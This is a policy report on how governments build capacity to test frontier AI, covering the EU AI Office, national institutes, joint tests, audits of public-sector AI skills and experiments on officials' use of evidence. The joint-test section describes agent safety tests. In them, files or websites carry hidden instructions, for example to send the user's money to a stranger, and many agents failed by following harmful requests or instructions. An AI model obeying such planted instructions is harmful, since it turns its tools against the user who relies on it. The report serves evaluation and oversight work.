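In May 2025 the European Commission invited bids for €9 million of technical assistance in six lots, five of which concern particular risks. *Your AI safety org could get EU funding*, a forum post encouraging researchers to bid, lists €2 million for cyberattacks and €1.8 million each for loss of control and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, asks contractors to hold workshops with the AI Office, agree on risk scenarios and thresholds, and build evaluation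 tools that only the Commission will have. Keeping the tools secret makes it harder for developers to train a model to pass the tests, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the tools.

The research organisation FAR.AI leads the group that won the lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Its partners include SecureBio, which had already won a contract for biological evaluations from CAISI (SecureBio (2026)). Sharing a contractor means the two governments don't each have to build the same expertise, but if SecureBio overlooks a danger, both may overlook it.

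Another partner, SaferAI, helped organise an open letter urging the Commission to use its new powers "with confidence and resolve". SaferAI's policy lead, Chloé Touzet, thinks the office should concentrate on the few companies that build the most capable models, which is sensible advice for a small office. But a company facing a fine might object that an organisation helping to define the thresholds for danger had publicly asked for firm enforcement. The office can protect itself by having its own staff set the thresholds and record their reasons, which again requires skilled staff.

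### Singapore, Japan, South Korea and China

Singapore designated an existing research centre at Nanyang Technological University as its AI safety institute in 2024. The institute mainly tests models and develops testing methods, using Moonshot, a Singaporean software platform. Other Singaporean bodies concentrate on finished products. The Infocomm Media Development Authority and the AI Verify Foundation launched a Global AI Assurance Pilot to try out ways of testing generative AI applications, according to GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives*. AI assurance is the testing, auditing and certification used to show others that an AI system can be trusted. A bank may learn from it whether its chatbot is fit for customers, but little about whether the underlying model could help an attacker.

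Japan set up its institute in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body that also works on cybersecurity. Much of its work is writing guidance on evaluation and coordinating ministries, though it also runs tests. South Korea opened its institute in November 2024 within the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state-funded laboratory. The country's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, provides for such an institute, whereas AISI and CAISI have no equivalent basis in statute. Neither the Japanese nor the South Korean institute is a regulator.

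China divides the work between a research network and a regulator. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which presented itself in 2025 as the counterpart of foreign institutes, is a network of existing universities, laboratories and think tanks. It mostly coordinates its members and represents them abroad, while they do the testing. The internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, has the power to keep a product off the market. Since 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register before they offer the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. This check grew out of content control, and a model that avoids forbidden topics can still be good at hacking.

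Author lists give a rough idea of how many people the Asian institutes can spare for joint work. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) count 12 Singaporean, seven Korean and five Japanese authors on a joint test from February 2025 in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*. The institutes may employ many others who worked on something else, so these numbers are not staff totals.

### The international network

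Ten members founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India are not members. In December 2025 the group renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), with Britain as coordinator (UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*). The new name omits the word "safety", which the British and American institutes had already dropped from theirs. In July 2026 the network published advice for third-party evaluators.

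The network has published three joint tests, all of which focus more on testing methods than on whether a particular model is dangerous. In late 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B on mathematics, reading and general knowledge. They used two software platforms, Inspect and Moonshot, and recorded every choice that might make their results differ, such as how much randomness they allowed in the model's answers.

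The second test, in February 2025, covered ten languages. It used more than 6,000 translated prompts to measure how well two models refused harmful requests. Another AI model scored the answers and people checked the scores. Adan and colleagues report that the people disagreed with the model in 18.9% of cases in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu, so disagreement was not confined to languages with little training data.

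### The third joint test

The third test, published in July 2025, examined AI agents. Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the strand on hacking. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account.

Singapore's strand tested a larger model whose developer keeps it closed, Model A, and a smaller one that anyone can download, Model B. The network has not published their names. Each model attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu. The agents had simulated tools, so nobody could lose real money or data. There were three kinds of task:

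- A user asks for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. The agent passes if it refuses.
- A user makes a harmless request, but a file or website contains a hidden instruction, such as one to send the user's money to a stranger. The agent passes if it does not carry out the hidden instruction and does not refuse the user's own request.
- A user's request is vague or carries a risk the user has not noticed, such as posting a set of messages that includes a password. The agent passes if it asks for clarification or completes the task without causing harm.

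People who knew each language marked the results, and two further models, C and D, judged them separately.

| | Lowest language | Highest language | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A: tasks passed | 33% | 57% | 46% |
| Model B: tasks passed | 14% | 35% | 23% |
| Judge C: disagreement with people | 15% | 36% | – |
| Judge D: disagreement with people | 23% | 41% | – |

The agents looked much less safe than the models in the earlier test of conversations, where some pass rates reached about 99%, although the models and tasks were different. Results were slightly better in English than in other languages overall, but only because of Model A.

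These pass rates reflect both safety and competence. In the vague tasks, an agent that could not operate its tools was marked as failing, as was one that leaked a password. In English, about 30% of harmless tasks failed during execution. A more capable agent would avoid many of those failures, but it might also finish harmful tasks that a less capable one only started. The sample was also small enough, at 156 tasks and a single run, that a pass rate of 46% is statistically compatible with a true rate of about 38% to 54%.

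The judges disagreed with people most in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and were usually more lenient. Some passed an agent that started a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, whereas people failed it for starting. In Mandarin, however, both judges were stricter than people. A government that relied only on such a judge could not correct the judge's bias by making the same adjustment in every language.

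Human markers also disagreed about whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name, and some were more willing than others to mark a result as impossible to assess. Each institute marked its own languages, so a strict team could make agents look unsafe in its language. Australia, Japan and South Korea checked Singapore's marking in English, which is a partial safeguard. Separating the agents' behaviour from the markers' habits would require several teams to mark the same results in every language.

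Countries also tried different methods. Under the standard instructions, the judge identified the type of task and then assessed the agent. Because the testers already knew the type of task, French researchers removed the first step, added a question about failed tool calls, and tried this version on another model. South Korean researchers varied the randomness of Model A's answers and found no significant effect on safety. In the hacking strand, more randomness made one of the two models less successful. These results are compatible because the models and tasks were different, and they show that a setting can be harmless in one test and distort another.

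Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office ran that strand, using two sets of capture-the-flag challenges. The choice of challenges affected success far more than instructions or tools did, and doubling the models' computing budget barely helped. That last result may not hold for newer models, since Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached its limit in AISI's test. Each model attempted every challenge ten times. On the easier set, results varied between attempts on 49% of the challenges for one model and 57% for the other. A single attempt would often have been misleading, which is a reason to be cautious about the fraud results, where each model had only one run per language.

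### Who designs the tests and who runs them

Adan and colleagues used the reports on all three tests to record what each member did. In the table, "designed" means the member led a test or contributed new tasks, measures or variations. Each count is out of the tests in which the member had a recorded role.

| Member | Led | Designed | Ran models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
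| United Kingdom | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| United States | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Japan | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Australia | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| France | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| South Korea | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| EU AI Office | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Kenya | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Canada | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

The EU AI Office has some of the strongest legal powers of any such body, but it ran tests that others had designed. Its powers give it access to models, but it still needs tests to run on them, which helps explain its contracts with FAR.AI and others. Singapore, by contrast, has plenty of experience in designing and running tests but no power to make a developer cooperate.

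Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the third test, so the test covered dangers Kenyans had chosen. Singapore ran those tasks and supplied the scoring method. Adan and colleagues call this arrangement a "control gap" because more resources on the same terms would not let Kenya decide what to test or repeat the work by itself. They want each participant to have direct access to the models and to lead part of a test.

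Their case is strongest on scoring, since the automatic judges did badly in Kiswahili and Kenyan staff were well placed to notice. But Canada, a rich country, did not run models either. The reports cannot show whether Kenya and Canada wanted to run models but could not, or preferred to leave that work to others. A small institute might reasonably decide that it can add most by focusing on its own language and local crimes.

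### The designs compared

Nobody has measured which of these designs leads to better decisions. The table compares powers and resources, but the bodies also differ in age, distance from the leading developers and what their governments want from them. For a fair comparison, several governments would need to assess the same model, record their decisions and check later how well each one turned out.

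A dash means the information is not in any of the works cited here, though it may still be public. "Not public" means the body or its government has withheld it. The staff figure for CAISI is the estimate from its budget.

| Body | Legal power over developers | Staff | Budget | Access to unreleased models | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Can demand information and access, restrict sales and impose fines | 145, including 38 in AI safety | €46.5 million (2025 figure) | Legal reach disputed | Companies questioned in August: not public. Contractors' new test tools: not public |
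| AISI (UK) | None | More than 100 technical staff | £66 million a year | Yes, by voluntary agreement | Publishes many results. Most sensitive tasks: not public |
| CAISI, now CAISSI (US) | None of its own | About 33 | $10–15 million a year | Yes, by voluntary agreement | Publishes on Chinese models. Recent results on American models: not public |
| Singapore's institute | None | – | – | – | Publishes joint tests. Models in the third test: not public |
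| Japan's institute | None | – | – | – | Publishes guidance and joint tests |
| South Korea's institute | None of its own, but a basis in law | – | – | – | Publishes joint tests |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | None; the internet regulator checks chatbots before launch | – | – | – | – |

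## Audits and surveys of AI skills inside government

The bodies that test frontier models are small parts of their governments. When AISI or its American counterpart finds that a model has become better at hacking, officials in tax offices, hospitals and energy departments have to work out what that means for the systems they run. Auditors and survey researchers have studied whether such officials have the skills to deal with AI, though mostly the skills to buy and use it rather than to judge the risks of frontier models. Both tasks need the same scarce specialists, however, and a department that can't check a supplier's claims will probably also struggle to assess a developer's safety report.

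### Buying AI without enough experts

The US Government Accountability Office audits federal agencies for Congress. For its report *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), auditors interviewed officials at the departments of Commerce, Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs, and at the General Services Administration, which negotiates many contracts for the whole government. They also studied in depth 13 purchases from all of these agencies except Commerce, and read 44 related contracts and agreements. The purchases ranged from facial recognition at airports to software that helps assess veterans' benefit claims.

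GAO sorted the problems officials described into six areas:

- too little access to experts such as data scientists and software engineers
- uncertainty about who owns the data and intellectual property
- buying procedures that are too slow for the technology
- difficulty defining what a system must do and writing it into a contract
- difficulty testing systems before purchase and monitoring them afterwards
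- unclear prices and running costs

The shortage of experts makes several of the other problems worse. Officials working on the benefit claims software had to set criteria for comparing suppliers' bids, but lacked the technical expertise to set good ones. A buyer in that position may reward whatever suppliers find easy to demonstrate. At CISA, the cyber agency that had to wait for access to Mythos Preview, officials needed data scientists and cybersecurity experts to check how well a contractor's system was detecting attacks. They had trouble getting them, which delayed the work.

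Testing is hard even for agencies that have experts. NIST officials told the auditors that no well-defined, universal AI tests exist, because AI services vary so much. The White House budget office says agencies should test a system before they sign a contract, and that any independent evaluation should use data the supplier cannot see. But deadlines can limit testing. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) bought a disaster-planning tool through an existing contract because a new one would have taken too long, and the existing terms did not let it require the supplier to carry out tests after the purchase.

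Agencies can make up for some of the missing expertise by buying carefully. Maven, a military programme that looks for potential targets in satellite and aerial images, gave several suppliers small contracts and tried out their products before committing to larger contracts. GSA repeats the same tests on leading chatbots to see whether new versions justify their higher prices. Somebody still has to design such tests, but one good team can do it for many agencies. Some offers can be rejected without a data scientist, as when the Army turned down targeting software that would have cost around $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year for the fleet.

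GAO made nearly the same recommendation to Defense, Homeland Security, Veterans Affairs and GSA. Each agency should require its officials to record the lessons of AI purchases and send them to a shared repository. All four agreed. Veterans Affairs had not recorded any lessons when it dropped software that searched veterans' survey answers for signs of suicidal thoughts, although it had several other AI projects on suicide prevention. It dropped the software because the improvement was too small to justify the extra cost.

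None of the recommendations is about hiring. Buyers can learn from a record of past purchases which contract terms worked, but not whether a new supplier's accuracy figures are true. Still, shared records would let one expert's work help many buyers. FEMA officials noticed that a model for assessing disaster damage was poor at distinguishing types of dwelling. They told the supplier but did not document the problem, so colleagues using the same contract after another disaster may have to discover it themselves.

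The audit can't show how common the shortage is, because the auditors chose the 13 purchases for variety and say the results do not generalise. The Defense Department alone had a list of more than 200 AI-related activities. The agreement among the five agencies is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the auditors picked out problems that most of the agencies had raised and then checked them with all five, and few officials would tell an auditor that they had plenty of experts. But Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* used different evidence, including federal jobs data and interviews with technologists from eight agencies, and also found that workforce constraints were slowing adoption. That makes it less likely that the shortage is just an excuse.

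### Staff cuts at the US tax agency

An agency can also lose skills it already had. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had 126 active uses of AI in June 2025, up from 10 in August 2022. It uses AI to help choose which tax returns to audit and to answer taxpayers' questions. The agency cut its staff during 2025, and its research and analytics group lost 63 people, MeriTalk reports. Some of the people who left the agency had supported its AI work. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told lawmakers, though, that an "AI boom" would partly make up for the cuts, according to FedScoop.

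GAO found that the IRS no longer had enough skilled employees to support or develop new AI tools. IRS officials had not identified which skills they needed, and the agency had no workforce plan, so it could not say how many people it needed.

The list of AI uses was also incomplete, so the rise from 10 to 126 is hard to interpret. Better record-keeping may explain some of the increase, and the true number may be higher than 126. Outsiders know even less, because 65 of the uses were too sensitive to publish or exempt as research. An incomplete list also hinders risk management, because staff can't assess tools they don't know their agency is using.

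### Britain's vacancies and old computers

In a survey by Britain's National Audit Office, 70% of government bodies said that difficulty recruiting and keeping staff with AI skills was a barrier to using AI. The parliamentary Public Accounts Committee drew on this survey in *Use of AI in Government* (2025), and also reported that around half of the roles advertised in civil service digital and data campaigns in 2024 went unfilled.

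The vacancy figure is more reliable than the 70%, which records what managers see as an obstacle. A body with ambitious plans may notice a shortage that a less ambitious one does not. The 70% also comes from a report published in March 2024, which is old for this technology. Vacancies are easier to count, but the figure covers all digital and data jobs and does not by itself show whether pay, slow hiring or a lack of good candidates caused the vacancies. The committee mentions uncompetitive pay. It had raised the skills gap repeatedly before and was "sceptical" that the latest reforms would succeed where earlier ones had failed.

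AISI avoided much of this problem by offering extra pay and using a special hiring route. It belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also leads on digital skills for the whole government. The committee doubted that the ministry had enough leverage over other departments to change much. A country can therefore have a leading AI testing institute while other departments lack staff who can understand its reports.

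The Public Accounts Committee found that nobody was systematically collecting the lessons of AI pilots, as the American auditors did a year later. It also found that 21 of the government's 72 highest-risk old computer systems had no funding for repairs. This lack of funding has become more worrying since AISI's Zero Energy test. Warning officials that AI can break into company networks is of limited use if they already know a system is weak but have no money to fix it.

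By October 2025 the committee was still unconvinced by the government's plans. It thought the AI Playbook, the official guidance for departments, did not fully address skills gaps or aversion to risk, according to Global Government Forum's *Skills gaps harming public sector AI adoption, warns UK spending watchdog*. The NAO has since published a guide (NAO, 2026) for the committees that oversee audit and risk in public bodies, with questions to ask when their organisation plans, introduces or expands AI. A committee member with no technical background could use it to question a chatbot project, but it is not designed for judging a model that the organisation will never use.

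### What governments report to the OECD

The OECD's *Digital Government Outlook 2026* (2026) gives the widest view of rich countries. Its survey of governments covers 36 OECD countries, but Germany and the United States did not take part.

| What governments reported | Countries out of 36 |
|---|---|
| Use AI in at least one area of government | 35 |
| Offer officials some kind of AI training | 32 |
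| Have an institution responsible for AI in the public sector | 30 |
| Give agencies central support for buying AI | 21 |
| Require a risk assessment before an AI system goes into use | 14 |
| Offer training on using AI in policymaking | 13 |
| Have internal committees that review AI use | 12 |
| Audit AI systems after they go into use | 11 |
| Measure the impact of any of their uses of AI | 10 |

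At least 21 of these governments use AI without requiring a risk assessment first. Half of the 36 say they consider evidence of potential savings or efficiency when deciding whether to adopt AI, but only 10 measure any impact afterwards. Many told the OECD that stronger controls were coming, often to comply with the EU's AI Act. Those controls may take longer than expected because the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems.

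Training is common but general, most often covering the practical use of AI tools (28 countries), their ethical use (22), and data privacy and security (20). South Korea's internet security agency offers a course closer to risk work, on monitoring and responding to attacks that use AI. Countries applying to join the OECD are further behind. Of the six with data, three offered training and none gave agencies central support for buying AI.

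The survey records whether something exists, which can hide large differences in what it does. Spain and Czechia both have an institution responsible for AI in the public sector. Spain's is a supervisory agency with a role in enforcing the AI Act, while Czechia's is an advisory committee that coordinates the national strategy and publishes action plans. Neither institution's existence shows that the country can test a frontier model. The survey also counts a government as a user of AI if it has just one chatbot.

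Britain shows how far a survey and an audit can differ. The OECD lists it among the consistently high performers, a group it credits with strong oversight bodies and ways of making algorithms transparent. The Public Accounts Committee found that public bodies had published only 33 records under the British transparency scheme by January 2025, which it considered slow progress. Both accounts can be right, because Britain had created the scheme, which earns credit in a survey, but few departments were using it. When the two kinds of source disagree about how well something works, the audit is usually the better guide, because auditors look at what officials have done.

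The data are also old. Most cover 2023 and 2024, ending more than 15 months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Some countries have improved since the data were collected, and others may have got worse, as the IRS example shows.

### Hiring and training programmes

OECD's *Building an AI‑ready public workforce* describes three ways for a government to get AI skills: outsourcing, hiring and training. It recommends building skills in-house, partly because a government that outsources everything ends up knowing less than its suppliers. This is a smaller version of the information asymmetry between AISI and frontier developers.

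France's beta.gouv.fr and the US Presidential Innovation Fellows programme recruit skilled people for time-limited digital projects. This gives governments access to specialists who would not want a civil service career, but they may take much of what they learn with them when they leave. Australia has instead created a Digital and Data Profession inside its public service, with its own recruitment, training and career paths.

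Training programmes differ mainly in length and audience. Estonia has a short online module called "ABC of AI", and Ireland runs an in-person "AI Masterclass for Senior Leaders". Austria's Federal Administrative Academy gives a certificate to officials who complete eight days of courses on AI, digital or data topics within three years. These officials should be better at questioning suppliers, but eight days of courses will not teach them to design a test like Zero Energy.

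The OECD also says that most public institutions have no structured way of identifying which AI skills they need, so the IRS is not unusual. Without one, an institution may buy whichever course is available and count attendance as progress. The brief gives these programmes as examples and does not compare their results. Controlled experiments would be needed to test whether training changes officials' decisions.

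### Asking officials and experts

Surveys of individuals could fill a gap in surveys of governments, since a ministry may offer a course that hardly anybody takes. Apolitical (2026), a company that provides online learning for public servants, reports that 5,000 of them from 26 countries completed its AI Readiness Check in 2025. The summary on its website does not give the questions or scores.

The sample is large, but participants volunteered through a training site called the Government AI Campus. If Apolitical had picked 5,000 officials at random, the survey's percentages would be accurate to within about 1.4 points. With volunteers, the error could be much larger, and a larger sample would not reduce it. People who visit an AI training site are probably more interested in AI than their colleagues, which would make governments look better prepared than they are. Some may have come because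 they felt unprepared, which would have the opposite effect. Apolitical also sells training, so it benefits if governments believe their staff need more of it. Its findings may still be right, but a government should check them against a test of its own staff before basing spending decisions on them.

Skills surveys that rely on self-assessment can also mislead, because officials' confidence may not match their competence. An official who has just learned how little three successes in ten attempts prove may feel less confident about reading a test report than a colleague who has never thought about it, but be more competent to do so.

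*Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, a 2025–26 student research project by Ebner, Jamal and colleagues, includes a smaller survey that dealt directly with dangerous AI. It covered 17 experts, including diplomats, policymakers, staff of international organisations, technical experts and academics. They rated how well the region they mainly worked in could prepare for AI risks, on a scale from 1 to 10. The average was 5.41, with answers from 3 to 8. The average was slightly lower among experts from Latin America and Africa (5.18) and slightly higher among diplomats (5.83).

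Of the 17 experts, 14 (82%) rated their concern about catastrophic risks at six or more on another ten-point scale. Even a random sample of this size with this result would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 57% to 96%, and this sample was not random. Ebner and colleagues had trouble reaching African experts and recruiting women, and few respondents came from companies.

The experts' reasons are more useful than the averages. Almost half explained their level of concern by mentioning weak institutions or a lack of governance capacity. A fifth, all of them diplomats, said they were less worried because they trusted governments to manage the risks. Diplomats may know of preparations that others can't see, or they may be reluctant to criticise their own side, but there are too few answers to tell which. Respondents said the main barriers to preparing for AI risks were a lack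 of political priority, legal authority, technical knowledge and shared interests. Only the third is a shortage of technical skill. This fits the experience of the American testing center, whose work seems to have had little influence on the decisions of June 2026.

### Auditing the risk assessments themselves

A rating of 5.41 is an opinion about capacity, but auditors can measure capacity more directly by examining the risk assessments that officials produce. American agencies that protect critical infrastructure, such as water and energy, had to assess the risks AI poses to their sectors, and GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reviewed the results. FedScoop's *DHS needs to beef up government’s AI risk assessments, watchdog says* reports that 16 of the 17 assessments covered potential risks, but none measured both the harm an event would do and its likelihood. Ten did not address how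 to reduce the risks, and the other seven did so only partly.

Estimating likelihood and severity is a basic part of risk management, and without it the rest is mostly guesswork. Suppose one danger has a 1 in 10 chance of causing 20 units of harm, and another has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing 10,000 units. The expected harm is 2 units for the first and 10 for the second. An assessment that only lists both dangers gives an official no reason to prioritize the second, and many people would start with the first because it is more likely.

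The agencies have a partial defence, because nobody has good data on how often AI will help someone attack a water system, and an invented number can be worse than none. But a rough range, with the reasons for it, would often be enough to decide whether to act.

It is also unclear whether the officials lacked the skill. GAO attributed the gap to guidance from the Department of Homeland Security, which had not asked agencies to measure harm and probability fully. Even competent officials who followed that guidance would have produced incomplete assessments. The department agreed to update it. If the next round of assessments still lacks estimates, that would suggest the guidance was not the main problem.

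Good assessments also need to reach the people who make decisions. In November 2026 the NAO reported on how British government bodies manage risks of all kinds, including pandemics, cyber incidents and failed projects. Many bodies had improved their risk management tools, frameworks and processes in recent years, but they varied much more in whether they used these to set priorities, make decisions and allocate money. Similarly, staff could easily end up updating an AI risk register every quarter without anyone consulting it before a minister makes a decision.

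Auditors could check for this by comparing the testers' account of a single result with the account in each later briefing, and with the reasons officials recorded for their decision. Anyone can do part of this for AISI's April test, because both the results and the ministers' letter are public. Only someone with access to the unpublished documents could do it for the American tests of June 2026. Congress could ask GAO to try, since it has experience of auditing sensitive programmes.

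## Controlled experiments on how officials learn from evidence

Randomised experiments can test whether a course or a clearer briefing leads officials to include likelihood in a risk assessment. Auditors can find that officials left it out, but can't tell whether the course or briefing would have prevented the omission. Most of these experiments concern schools, taxes and health rather than AI. They suggest that officials want evidence and sometimes act on it, but are poor at judging how strong it is.

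### Officials want evidence but misjudge its strength

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments with Brazilian local governments. In one, 764 officials from 579 municipalities, about half of them mayors, estimated how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their municipality. Each had 100 lottery tickets for a trip to the United States and could give some up to learn the result of a real study. On average they offered 45 tickets, worth about $36, and 99% offered at least one.

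Officials who saw a result typically gave it about a third of the weight and their earlier belief two-thirds. An official who had expected a gain of 0.4 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely scores vary between people) and then read that a study had found 0.1 would end up at about 0.3. But about 28% did not change their estimate, and 15% moved it in the wrong direction, although some of this may be due to rounding, since officials could answer only in steps of 0.1.

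How far an official should move depends on how precise the study is. In the standard statistical model, which goes back to Thomas Bayes, the rule is:

new estimate = old estimate + k × (study result − old estimate), where k = V(old) ÷ [V(old) + V(study)]

V is the variance, a measure of uncertainty equal to the square of the standard deviation. Suppose an official believes that an AI model raises novice hackers' success rate by 10 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 5, and a study then finds 20 points. If the study's standard deviation is also 5, k is 25 ÷ 50, or a half, and the official should raise the estimate to 15 points. If the study's standard deviation is 10, k is 25 ÷ 125, or a fifth, and the official should raise the estimate to 12 points.

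The Brazilian officials did give larger studies more weight, but not enough. A study from Colombia covered 11 times as many children as one from Jamaica. If precision depends only on sample size, officials should have given the Colombian study 11 times as much weight, relative to their earlier beliefs, as the Jamaican one, but they gave it only 1.8 times as much. Hjort and colleagues cannot say whether officials trusted the small study too much or the large one too little. An official with the same habit might treat three successful attacks in ten attempts as nearly as informative as 300 in 1,000.

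Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, found a similar weakness. Their participants included government officials, aid agency staff and researchers, and came mainly from workshops run by the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank, where 162 of 526 eligible attendees completed the survey. Participants assigned probabilities to the possible effects of a development programme, then revised them after seeing new results. Vivalt and Coville randomly varied both the results and their confidence intervals.

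Participants paid too little attention to the width of the intervals and gave more weight to good news than to bad. Together these biases could lead them to expect an effect almost 10% larger than the Bayesian rule would give from the same starting beliefs. They also became overconfident, with a 95% confidence range 31% narrower than it should have been. The researchers in the sample showed no clear advantage in revising their beliefs, so technical training may not correct these biases. But the policymakers started out more optimistic and more confident than the researchers, despite knowing less about the programmes.

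The two papers' findings on good news differ. Hjort and colleagues found that the Brazilian officials gave it about the same weight as bad news. Their estimate for the large studies was imprecise, and people at a development bank workshop may be unusually keen for programmes to work. It is also unclear what would count as good news about AI. A minister hoping for investment might believe a reassuring test result too readily, while a security official might be quicker to believe an alarming one.

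Better presentation helps with the other bias. In Vivalt and Coville's experiments, participants came closer to the Bayesian rule when they saw a study's sample size instead of the equivalent confidence interval. They also responded more to new information when they also saw the range covering the middle half of the likely values. A briefing on an AI test could therefore state the number of attempts next to the success rate. Vivalt and Coville also cite other researchers' experiments in which group deliberation, pooled results and decision aids had some success.

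### From a briefing to a policy

Hjort and colleagues' other experiment tested whether officials act on evidence. It followed 1,818 mayors who attended a national convention, a random 881 of whom were invited to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. A local instructor presented the results of several trials, showed a sample letter and handed out a short policy brief. Interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later and reached 81% of them.

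About 32% of the municipalities in the control group used reminders. Attending the session raised this by an estimated 10.3 percentage points, but the result fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance and is compatible with anything from roughly no effect to 21 points. Only 37.9% of the invited mayors attended, so the estimated gain was about four more municipalities using reminders for every 100 invitations, which is still worthwhile for a 45-minute talk.

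Tax officials in the invited mayors' municipalities, who did not attend the session, also had more accurate beliefs about the letters afterwards, perhaps because the mayors passed on the brief. But the experiment can't show that the research findings persuaded anyone. Some mayors may simply have learned that such letters exist, and a recommendation without the findings might have worked as well.

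### Teaching officials to judge evidence

The Brazilian sessions gave mayors an answer, whereas Mehmood, Naseer and Chen (2021), in *Training Policymakers in Econometrics*, tried to teach officials in Pakistan to tell good evidence from bad. The paper calls the participants deputy ministers, but they were civil servants who had just entered an elite service through a competitive exam. About 200 of 15,000 candidates pass the exam each year, and 190 of the 213 in the chosen year took part.

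Each official chose between *Mastering 'Metrics*, an introduction to working out cause and effect from data, and a self-help book. A lottery then decided which book they received, and the researchers accounted for the original choice when comparing the groups. Officials wrote two essays of about 1,500 words, one summarising the book they received and one applying it to their jobs. Four months later they watched a lecture by one of the book's authors and discussed it. The best essays won vouchers worth up to $150.

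The full course had large effects. Officials who took it rated the importance of quantitative evidence 50% higher than the self-help group did. They may have been polite to the trainers, but politeness is less likely to explain their results in the training academy's own exams, where they scored 0.8 standard deviations higher in research methods and 0.5 higher in public policy. A gain of 0.8 would lift an average official above nearly four-fifths of the control group.

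Six months after the officials received the books, they chose whether a small city should treat schoolchildren for intestinal worms or build school computer labs. The researchers recommended the computer labs, so that anyone trying to please them would choose the labs. Officials then read that a randomised study had found that deworming raised hourly earnings by 13% up to 20 years later. Among the trained officials, the share choosing deworming rose from 40% to 80%. The change came from those who had expected a smaller benefit than the study found. The untrained officials hardly changed their beliefs about deworming.

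That last result is odd, because the Brazilian officials took no such course and still gave a new study about a third of the weight. The topics, questions and officials all differed, so these two papers can't show which result is more typical.

According to slides for a later version of *Training Policymakers in Econometrics* (Mehmood, Chen and Naseer, 2023), the training also affected real decisions. A year later, trained officials were twice as likely to recommend funding for policies backed by randomised trials, and the amounts they recommended tripled. Their recommendations for other policies did not change. At the time of the slides, a follow-up trial with 230 tax officers had not yet been analysed.

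Effects may well be smaller elsewhere. Mehmood and colleagues state that about 200 people were enough to detect an effect of 0.23 standard deviations. The usual formula puts the smallest detectable effect at about 0.40, unless data such as earlier exam scores predicted two-thirds of the variation in the results. The exam gains exceed 0.40, but small trials that find an effect tend to overestimate it. These officials were also at the start of their careers, and the course counted towards 5% of their graduation requirements. A busy department head may put in less effort. Mehmood's website does not list a published version of the paper, and another team should try to replicate results this large.

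### Trials of AI training

In *AI Education as State Capacity* (Mehmood, Naseer and Chen, 2024), the same three researchers randomly assigned senior Pakistani bureaucrats to workshops on AI. Those who attended became more willing to adopt AI and allocated more funding to digitisation. Members of the public using an online platform also rated their effort more highly, particularly in land disputes. The researchers separately assigned some officials at random to "AI fairness activism", which had the opposite effect on willingness, funding and ratings.

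So officials' attitudes to AI are easy to change in either direction, and spending changes with them. But this does not show that either group became better at judging AI. The extra digital spending may have been wise or wasteful, and the officials who became more cautious may have spotted real problems or given up a useful tool. A course that makes all officials more enthusiastic, or all more worried, may not help them assess risk well.

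Chen, Mehmood and Naseer (2021), in *Training Policymakers in AI*, had registered a plan for an experiment more closely related to risk. They intended to assign 300 deputy ministers to a workshop on the benefits of AI, a workshop on its dangers, or no training. The outcomes they listed were how important officials thought AI was for policy and what policies they adopted. The plan did not include a test of whether officials could recognise a danger, even for those assigned to the workshop on dangers.

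Other trials concern the use of AI. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, divided 1,559 Pakistani judges into three groups. The first received an AI assistant and training designed for it, the second received the assistant and general training on technology and law, and the third received only the general training. The targeted training made judges more likely to adopt the assistant. A trial in the AEA RCT Registry (2026), due to start in August 2026, covers attitudes to evidence-based policymaking and to AI tools that support it. Its organisers plan to measure attitudes with a 28-item questionnaire and practice with a single survey question.

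None of these trials measured whether officials became better at assessing AI risks, compared ways of presenting an AI test result, or randomly assigned legislators to see different arguments about AI. Most of the training trials also come from overlapping teams in one country. For example, *Altruism in governance* (Mehmood, Naseer and Chen, 2024) found that empathy training raised altruism among Pakistani junior ministers by at least 0.4 standard deviations, but nobody knows whether British or Kenyan officials would respond the same way.

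### Why AI risk is harder

Officials' interest in evidence and their mistakes in weighing it probably carry over to AI, since neither seems specific to taxes or schools. The effects of evidence on policy are less likely to carry over. A reminder letter is cheap, a mayor can order one without asking anybody, and no powerful company objects. Restricting an AI model is expensive and contentious, and the people who understand the test rarely make the decision.

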